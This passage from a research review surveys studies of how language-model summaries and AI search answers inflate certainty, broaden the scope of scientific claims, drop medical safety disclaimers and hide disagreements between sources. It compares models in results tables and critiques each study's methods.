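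Balancing overstatement and understatement helps people who average over many rewrites more than it helps someone reading only one. A reader could correct for a model that always overstated by discounting everything it wrote, but that doesn't work when the model understates about as often. Part of the remaining 40% is probably noise in the judging, since the judge saw differences between equally certain texts 13% of the time, but that rate is too low to account for all of it.

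Models normally choose each next word partly at random from the likely candidates. Under greedy decoding, where they always take the likeliest word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes were inflations. The likeliest wording is therefore, on average, a more confident one, so random choice doesn't explain the tendency. Suggested reasons include the habits of science journalism and the training that makes models sound helpful.

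Another approach is to have a second model check the finished rewrite. Kaliutau (2026) tested such checks in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. He planted one change in each of 80 short passages, such as replacing "some streams" with "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the passage still had the same meaning. In one condition, the rest of the passage was unchanged. In another, a model had reworded the surrounding sentences but left the altered sentence as it was. The last condition used the same reworded passages but told the four models to check a list of features, including qualifications, frequency, scope and certainty.

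| Checking model | Wrongly approved, only one change | Wrongly approved, passage reworded | Wrongly approved, reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Every model missed far more changes when the surrounding prose was also different, as it usually is in a paraphrase or summary. Sometimes a model detected a change but approved the passage anyway. DeepSeek approved a reworded passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that change.

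A specific question thus worked much better than a general one about meaning. This is a reason to be cautious about audits that ask a model only whether a source supports a claim, since the model may accept a claim that has the right content but too much certainty. The result also supports the method of Belem and colleagues, who asked their judge directly about confidence.

The checklist may look better here than it would in use. Kaliutau chose changes that were easy to interpret, and the test included no fully reworded passages with their meaning intact, so we can't tell how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject. It may also lead to wrong rejections, since GLM used it and rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. In a review of 24 of the reworded passages, 20 appeared to change the meaning in another way too, so the rewording did more than disguise the planted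 change.

### Answers built from search results

An answer drawn from several web pages has no single source sentence to compare it with, so in *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted words instead. They put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and collected Google's AI Overviews for the same queries. They later added the search service Perplexity, running xAI's Grok. A standard word-counting program calculated the share of tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and of certainty words, such as "always" and "never", in each answer.

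| | GPT-4o-mini, no search | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Certainty words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 | 190 |

Compared with GPT-4o-mini without search, the same model with search used 40% less tentative language, and AI Overviews used 60% less. According to the paper's abstract, search reduced tentative language "while preserving confidence language", but in the paper's own figures certainty words also fell, by 30% and 50%. Because they fell less than tentative words did, the ratio of certainty words to tentative ones rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

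The share of tentative words in an answer also depends on the answer's length. Multiplying average length by average share gives about 2.2 tentative words per answer for GPT-4o-mini without search (87 × 0.025) and about 2.1 with search (140 × 0.015). On this rough estimate, search made the typical answer longer but removed almost no tentative words. AI Overviews do contain fewer, at about 0.8 per answer. Perplexity's answers contain the most, at about 4, although their share is slightly below that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

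A more important limitation for judging faithfulness is that these answers were compared with another model's answers from memory, not with the web pages they cite. Huang and colleagues suggest that search systems sound more assertive than "the underlying sources warrant", but they did not compare the certainty of individual claims with the cited pages. A model that has just looked up a date has good reason to drop the "probably" it would have used from memory. The comparison with Google also involves a different model and a smaller set of questions, since an overview appeared for only 57.8% of the queries.

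The study points to a way certainty can rise without rewriting. Both GPT-4o-mini with search and Google drew disproportionately on pages that used more causal and certainty words. If a system cites a cautious page and a confident one but takes most of its content from the confident one, the answer will sound confident even if every sentence is faithful to its source.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, did compare answers with their sources, and tested newer models. They studied research agents, which read many documents and write a long report with citations. They extracted the main conclusions from each report. One model then searched all the documents the report cited for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge compared the conclusion with this evidence and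 scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or 5 as severe. The ranges below cover four sets of research questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
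| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

In one example, a report concluded that one approach to generating images "appears more promising" than another. In a paper it cited, people rated the preferred approach's images higher, but a table in the same paper showed that approach doing worse on another test. An auditor who checked only whether a citation supported the conclusion would have approved it.

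These percentages aren't comparable with the distortion rates for single sentences. The score combines certainty with scope and measures only overstatement, so it can't show whether other conclusions were too cautious. Searching every cited document for objections is also a demanding test. Gemini's reports cited the most material, so there were more places to find objections. However, within each system, reports that cited more documents did not score noticeably worse, so the amount of cited material is unlikely to be the main reason for Gemini's result.

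GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it had one of the lowest rates of overstatement. Whether a system opens its sources therefore can't be the only reason some systems overstate more than others, though opening more pages may still help a given system, as Singha Roy and colleagues argue.

### When the source is already too certain

All these comparisons take the source's certainty as the standard. But a model often reads only part of a paper. The full text may be behind a paywall, and some systems, like the one in the headache study, search databases of abstracts. If the abstract is more confident than the paper, a faithful summary of the abstract will be too confident as well.

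In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) looked for this difference in eight journals from the publisher MDPI. He had GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, read whole articles and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Between 193 and 2,955 articles per journal had all three sections. In six of the eight journals, the main claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually weigh their results. In the humanities and social science journals, the claim was similarly strong in all three sections.

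No people checked the model's ratings. Thelwall argues that they didn't need to, because the question is how a model would interpret the text. That is partly reasonable, but the model had the whole article when it rated the abstract, and a system that reads only the abstract might judge it differently. The study also didn't have a model write any summaries, so it is plausible but untested that a confident abstract leads to an overconfident summary.

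Human writers also overstate research findings. Kaliutau cites work by Sumner and colleagues on health news, which found that 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not.

Abstracts may also be getting more confident, at least in machine learning. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared nearly 45,000 papers submitted to four major conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the abstracts, hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. An average abstract has 177 words, so hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

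Jang and colleagues think this is consistent with researchers using AI to write or polish their abstracts. They reason that if the field had become bolder, assertive words would have increased as well. The pattern resembles what happens when models rewrite scientific findings, but the researchers didn't identify which abstracts AI had helped to write.

Two other figures suggest that AI is not the whole explanation. Thelwall cites a count that found hedges in the journal Science declining between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If the other abstracts had kept their hedges, the modified ones would have had to lose nearly all of theirs to produce a fall of 22.8%. The share of AI-edited abstracts was probably higher at machine-learning conferences, and higher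 still by 2025, which makes AI a more plausible explanation but doesn't confirm it.

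## How limits and warnings drop out

A summary can keep every hedge in its source and still mislead by broadening a claim. In one study, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions (a type of early heartbeat) than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Adding "suggest" makes the claim sound less certain, but the summary turns a finding about the people in the study into a claim about the effect of coffee in general.

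In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original research.

### Three ways to broaden a claim

The coffee summary turns a past result into a general statement in the present tense. Such statements are often generics, which describe a whole category without a number or a word like "some" or "most". For example, "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children.

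A summary can also turn a result into advice. Researchers studying the design of public information wrote that their study had "immediate implications for government communicators". In Claude 2's summary, this became advice that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". Peters and Chin-Yee point out that researchers sometimes avoid such recommendations because their evidence is too weak.

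A summary can also leave out the conditions of the study. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses and the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this summary as too broad because of its general, present-tense wording, so they would not have counted a past-tense sentence that left out the doses.

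Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, measured the loss of one such condition, the age of the people studied. They gave three models, all small or old by today's standards, the abstracts of the studies behind 44 published medical reviews. They compared the age information in the models' summaries with that in the reviews. The models kept less of it for studies of adults under 60 than for studies of children or older people. Perhaps models treat adults as the default and don't mention them. A reader who doesn't know that a trial excluded older people may apply its results to an 80-year-old parent.

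### How often models broadened claims

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as Nature and Science. Two researchers classified a text as "generalized" if its conclusions included at least one generic, present-tense result or recommendation, and otherwise as "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, reclassified 100 of the texts. Peters and Chin-Yee report close agreement, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

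The models received up to three prompts. One was only a request for a summary, one included an instruction to work "step by step", and one included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows what percentage of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The figure for the abstracts themselves was 20%.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
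|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

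Peters and Chin-Yee calculated each model's rate of overgeneralization by subtracting the abstracts' own rate of 20%. The three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3) had rates of 26% to 73%, depending on the model and prompt. Changes in scope were much more one-sided than changes in certainty, with the six newer models narrowing a claim in at most 7% of summaries.

The result rests mainly on medical research, because this method can't detect when a summary broadens a conclusion that was already "generalized" in the original. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion, and 88 of those must have been among the 100 from multidisciplinary journals.

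Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but with the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 account for almost the whole rise. The average was 38.5% for the first four models in the table and 52% for the six newer ones. Without those two models, the newer average is 39.5%.

They also recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is weak support for preferring Claude 3.7 to ChatGPT-4.5, since their rates were 40% and 41%. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5's summaries as significantly broader than the originals, but the p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold they had set. The advice also fits newer results poorly, since Claude models overstated their conclusions about twice as often as OpenAI's in the 2026 tests of research agents.

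### Models against medical experts

Peters and Chin-Yee also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full medical articles. They compared the results with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, which medical experts write for other experts. The odds of containing a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the expert ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

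The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Here, the odds ratio is:

Odds ratio = odds that an AI summary is generalized ÷ odds that an expert's summary is generalized

The paper's abstract describes this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which sounds like five times as many summaries. That reading is roughly right only when the event is rare. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalized, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 1.21, so the models' share would be 55%, less than three times as high. If the experts' share were 50%, the models' would be 83%. The odds ratio for LLaMA 3.3's summaries against the original abstracts was 39, but a share of 20% can't become 39 times as large, because it would exceed 100%.

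An odds ratio also does not measure how far each claim was broadened, or whether the broader claim was false. Coffee, for example, may well have no effect on early heartbeats in general. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims, so they measured faithfulness rather than accuracy.

The interval of 3.06 to 7.70 reflects chance variation, but not the choice of models or human writers. The paper's figures imply odds ratios from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek, and the comparison did not include Claude. Experts writing for experts have good reason to keep a study's conditions in their summaries, while the models had no instructions about their audience. Press officers, who often want attention for a finding, might have done worse than the experts.

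*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, reports a faithfulness of 88.9% for AI summaries and 61.6% for expert-written summaries for the public. But the two groups of summaries came from different datasets, so the comparison isn't fair. People explaining research to the public may also add background, which such a test can count against them.

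### Do newer models still do it?

Newer models have since replaced every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and no one seems to have directly replicated their study with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from tests of related tasks, in which current models still broadened claims.

Singha Roy and colleagues found overgeneralization, which they call scope expansion, in the research agents' reports. They also found conclusions that could not have come from any single source. One report said that three techniques, used together, would let very large models run without becoming much slower. Each technique can reduce computation in particular settings, but the cited evidence did not come from tests of all three together.

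In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current models whether research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the models could not see. One was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially", citing a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

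On these 40 questions, the models described a cited paper as answering all or nearly all of the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. Zyskind chose questions that earlier papers had not answered, so this is not a general error rate. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. They could identify a paper's limits when asked about them, but left them out of ordinary answers.

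### Prompts and temperature

Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies made overgeneralization worse, nearly doubling the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of DeepSeek's summaries with such conclusions rose from 46% to 87%, though Claude 3.5's fell from 31% to 24%. As a possible explanation, Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test the idea. The prompt didn't mention scope, which may explain why it didn't help, but not why it made the problem worse.

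More specific instructions have worked better, as they did for certainty. Singha Roy and colleagues told two models to rewrite their research reports so that the claims matched the evidence. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 26%, and to 12% when the model also received the full text of the documents it had cited. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell from 61% to 44% with the instructions alone, and to 25% with both. Sonnet 5 had originally opened only 2% of the pages it cited, so it couldn't report limits that were stated only in the pages it hadn't opened.

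Peters and Chin-Yee also advise users to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable word, and greedy decoding increased certainty distortion in the experiments by Belem and colleagues.

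The two results need not conflict, because scope and certainty can change separately. Suppose a paper says that a drug "may have helped" 40 patients. A summary could drop the doubt and say that the drug helped those 40 patients, or it could keep the doubt but extend the claim to patients in general. A model's most likely wording could therefore keep the past tense and the 40 patients but lose the "may". The studies also used different models and tasks (whole abstracts in one, mostly single sentences in the other), and neither measured both kinds of change. A low temperature may still help keep claims from being broadened, but it doesn't prevent every kind of unfaithful summary, and many chatbots don't let users change it.

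### Why one sentence misleads some readers and not others

The effect of a generic also depends on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 192 laypeople, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 research conclusions, some written as generics ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), some in the past tense and some hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how credible it was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

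Overall, people rated generics as applying more widely than the same findings in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or with a hedge (by 0.30 points). The table shows how other groups' ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | Scope | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

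"Statins reduce the risk" doesn't specify whose risk, so readers have to infer who it applies to. Researchers know that such a sentence is usually based on a particular sample, so they may read it narrowly. Laypeople are more likely to think it applies to people in general, perhaps including themselves. A scientist could therefore check an AI summary, find nothing wrong with it and pass it on to someone who reads it more broadly.

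The human groups differed modestly, by half a point or less. Peters and colleagues had no correct answer for how widely each finding applied, so the ratings can't show which group was right. The models' ratings are patterns in their output, not beliefs, but they may help explain why models write so many generics. When asked to choose the best wording for a finding, ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic 52% of the time, while only 6% of people did. Most people (64%) preferred "this study suggests", and DeepSeek mostly agreed with them.

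Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers make models summarize research in the past tense. The survey gives some support for this, since the past tense made findings seem narrower and slightly more credible (by 0.05 points). But it lowered psychologists' ratings of scope by about half a point more than laypeople's, so it may work less well for laypeople, who need it most.

### Missing safety warnings

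Advice to see a doctor is another kind of limit, since it marks where a general answer is no longer enough. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025 for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the searches. Only 11% of the overviews advised consulting a health professional, 9% as something important or necessary and 2% as an option.

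Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need this advice. Someone who asks when babies start to smile probably doesn't need to be told to see a doctor. The advice was more common in answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether infants can safely have juice. Between 13% and 21% of those overviews called it important or necessary, depending on how the question was worded. But a low rate on everyday questions doesn't mean that Google's overviews miss emergencies. In the September 2026 test of health questions, they nearly always advised emergency care with appropriate urgency.

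The audit also can't show that Google's model removed warnings, because the researchers did not check whether the cited pages had any. Featured snippets, which Google extracts from a web page, included such advice even less often, in 7% of cases. Both formats are short, which may matter as much as the AI rewriting.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025, they put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Unlike Hu and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, so the 11% and the 0.97% do not form a single trend.

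The yearly averages depend heavily on which models they include. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The 2024 average was 7.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%, and the other eight models from that year averaged about 1.3%. Rates still fell within companies. OpenAI's fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, and Google's fell to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

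Even when disclaimers were common, they were often missing where a mistake could do immediate harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The adaptation matters because an identical disclaimer on every answer can't help readers tell good answers from bad ones.

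## How disagreement between sources disappears

A summary of several sources can also leave out their disagreement. In 1462, the forces of Vlad the Impaler attacked an Ottoman camp by night near Târgoviște, in what is now Romania. Suppose a Romanian history puts the Ottoman dead at 15,000 and a Turkish one at 1,500, figures taken from a hypothetical example in *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026). A model summarizing both has four main options.

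| Treatment | Possible summary | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Report both | "Romanian historians put the dead at 15,000, Turkish historians at 1,500." | Sees the conflict, but has to judge it |
| Choose one | "About 15,000 Ottomans died." | Cannot tell that there is a conflict |
| Average | "About 8,250 Ottomans died." | Gets a figure that no source gives |
| State the majority view as settled | "Historians agree that about 15,000 died." | Believes in an agreement that does not exist |

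Choosing one figure is the hardest of these errors to catch, because the figure has a source. A range, such as "between 1,500 and 15,000", is less misleading than an average. But it doesn't show who claims which figure, and it suggests that some historians favor a number in between.

A figure can look well established only because several sources copied it from the same place. If four books give 15,000 and one gives 1,500, all four may have taken the higher figure from one chronicle. Similarly, in medicine, several papers may report a single trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers 14 selected clinical comparisons, found that models give such repeated reports too much weight.

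A real majority of sources can also be wrong. In one test from *ConflictScore*, by Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. When the researchers pointed out that its source pages disagreed and asked it again, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing gum was illegal.

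### Conflicts of fact, interpretation and date

When two sources give different death tolls for the same event, they disagree about a fact. One figure is closer to the truth, even if nobody can now establish which. A summary should attribute each figure to its source and include any reason to prefer one, such as its source having been written nearer the time.

The disagreement over whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination is more about interpretation than fact. The two sides could agree on every event of that night and still disagree, so a summary should include both views and who holds each.

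Sources sometimes disagree because they were written at different times. A search for the number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage may return pages that give 35, 37 and 38. The older pages are out of date, so presenting these figures as rival estimates would mislead readers. The summary should give the newest figure.

Tests of AI systems don't always distinguish a disagreement between sources from an update. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo schedules an event for October 28 and a website notice moves it to October 29. An answer that gives only October 28 scores 0, while one that reports both dates and announces "a conflict regarding the date" scores 1. But someone who wants to attend would find "October 29, moved from October 28" more useful.

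Some sources only seem to conflict. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity in 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated, it answered yes, although some of the pages it had found listed exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. Those exceptions don't contradict the general advice to get vaccinated, so a good answer would give the advice and then the exceptions, rather than present the pages as two sides of a debate.

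### How often models hide a conflict

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models handle each kind of conflict between sources appropriately. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Human annotators labelled the kind of conflict, if any, in the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each model's answer handled the conflict appropriately, and its judgments matched people's on 89 of 100 answers.

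The table shows the share of appropriate answers from the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash in "thinking" mode. In the second condition, the model first had to name the kind of conflict. In the third, the researchers told it the correct kind.

| Search results | Ordinary prompt | Model names the conflict first | Model told the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
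| Different but compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

When opinions conflicted, the model typically failed by giving only one view, or by giving several but strongly favoring one. Yet across all the questions, the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences. An answer can therefore hide a disagreement even when the search results support every factual sentence in it.

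Naming the conflict first doubled the model's success with conflicting opinions but slightly reduced it when the sources agreed. When the sources agreed, the model's usual mistake was to hedge or offer alternatives even though the answer was clear.

The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these figures are not rates for everyday use. Estimates of how common conflicts are vary widely. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues cite research in which 25% of unambiguous questions brought up contradictory evidence. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, cited pages conflicted on only 1.4% of the claims in AI Overviews. The 1.4% is a share of claims rather than questions, and it leaves out any dissenting page that Google found but did not cite.

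*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports similar results in a simpler setting. Models answered questions from text collections of about 1,000 words that contained two incompatible answers. Nearly every response gave one answer and did not mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages explanation, but even without that instruction the models did not mention most of the conflicts.

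Models also omit disagreements when answering from memory. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure details on which web pages disagree, and asked 32 models to answer them without any documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52.4% of the time and only one 45.3% of the time. Models gave both more often when the less common account appeared in more documents, which suggests that they may not retain a rarely repeated account from training.

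Giving both accounts is not always better, however. The expected answer to one question about Mother Teresa's birth date includes both August 26 and August 27, 1910. Biographies generally give August 26 as her birth and August 27 as her baptism, so the second date is a common mistake, and leaving it out does not make a model's answer worse.

### When reporting both sides misleads

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favors one. Its example is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but said it was "OK" for others to keep questioning it. Suppose the figure of 1,500 dead came from an army's own records and the 15,000 from a poem written two centuries later. A summary that gave both figures without their origins would mislead readers, even though it reported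 each source correctly.

In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the stronger side when studies disagree. They gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. For 780 of the questions, the abstracts contradicted one another, but expert reviewers judged one conclusion to be better supported, for instance because it came from a randomized trial and the opposing evidence was preliminary. A good answer had to state that conclusion and mention the opposing findings as a limitation.

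Even when the prompt described the conflict and told the models to choose, they reached the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. When the abstracts agreed, the same models matched the reviewers on 84% to 96% of questions. Of the answers that failed on the conflicting abstracts, 69% gave no main conclusion. Asked whether a gene variant affects the risk of colorectal cancer, Qwen3.6-35B listed the opposing studies without giving a conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that the variant lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) among the abstracts.

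Not all of these failures are false balance. One question was about how the heart hormone ANP affects renin, an enzyme made in the kidney. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin and others found that it inhibits renin, and the reviewers chose inhibition. Leaving that question open seems defensible. In 42% of its failures, Gemini chose a different conclusion from the reviewers, but one that an abstract supported. Zhang and colleagues also ran Gemini and GPT-6.1 Terra with little or no reasoning before the answer, so both might do better in ordinary use.

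The models in Google's test tended to take a side when they should have described a debate. Those in Zhang and colleagues' test tended to make the opposite mistake, perhaps partly because every answer had to include a section on limitations. A general instruction to be balanced or decisive would correct one error and encourage the other, so the model has to recognize which kind of conflict the sources have. When Zhang and colleagues asked for that directly, the models correctly identified only about half of the 780 contradictions on average, and misclassified another 35% as differences that the studies' conditions could explain.

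*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found no sign that pressure from users made false balance worse in three models. When users expressed skepticism about science, none of the models gave more weight to the other side, and a Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often.

### Merging opinions before writing

Summarization programs were losing minority views before chatbots existed. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) describe early programs that summarized product reviews by picking out sentences about frequently mentioned features, which favors the majority. Later programs wrote new sentences but tended to blend varied opinions into a single sentiment, a fault researchers named opinion smoothing.

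Aghaebe and colleagues propose settling what the reviews collectively say before a model writes any prose. They tested this on reviews of 914 films, with about 94 short reviews per film, in three steps:

1. A model turns each review into a set of beliefs, marking aspects such as the plot, script and pacing as positive or negative.
2. A mathematical rule merges the sets. It considers every possible description of the film, counts how many of the reviewers' judgments each one contradicts, and keeps the description with the lowest total.
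3. A model puts each merged belief into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

Take ten invented reviews. Nine praise the performances and one criticizes them, while four praise the pacing and six criticize it. The total distance of a description is the number of judgments it contradicts:

| Description of the film | Judgments contradicted | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Good performances, poor pacing | 1 + 4 | 5 |
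| Good performances, good pacing | 1 + 6 | 7 |
| Poor performances, poor pacing | 9 + 4 | 13 |
| Poor performances, good pacing | 9 + 6 | 15 |

The rule picks the first description, which leaves out the four critics who liked the pacing. When the distances are simply added up, as they are here, merging gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting.

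The baseline below is a direct prompt that gave the model all the reviews and asked for a summary reflecting the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on four criteria, including whether they covered contested opinions and showed the contrast between reviewers. The figures are averages of the four ratings.

| Model | Direct prompt | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.3 | 6.7 |
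| Llama 8B | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Merging greatly helped the two Llama models, made no real difference to the Qwen models, and seems to have made GPT-5 slightly worse. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the smaller Qwen model did as well as GPT-5 with the direct prompt. In Aghaebe and colleagues' printed example, both Llama models responded to the direct prompt with programming code or instructions instead of a summary. Part of the Llama models' gain may therefore come from an easier writing task rather than better treatment of disagreement.

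The printed summaries also cast doubt on whether merging preserves disagreement. After merging, Llama 3B wrote that a film had "strong performances and striking visuals" but a shallow plot. This contrasts aspects of the film without telling the reader that critics disagreed about any of them. GPT-5's summary, produced with the direct prompt, separated what critics faulted from what received "some praise". Keeping the vote counts for each aspect and passing them to the model that writes the summary would preserve more of the disagreement than the merged result does.

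### Telling a model to preserve the conflict

A simpler approach is to ask the model to report the disagreement. Creanga and colleagues took conflicting claims about the night attack from the Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia and had a model summarize them with four different prompts. A language model, in a separate run, then rated the summaries from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
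|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often adopted one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. The last prompt's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Creanga and colleagues defined neutrality as attributing claims to each tradition without endorsing either, which is almost exactly what that prompt instructed the model to do. The test also covered only one event and used no human raters. The historian prompt scored nearly as well without mentioning conflict, so the bare request to summarize may be the main problem.

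By this definition, a summary that gave invented history the same weight as good scholarship would also be neutral. Creanga and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend combining such prompts with fact-checking.

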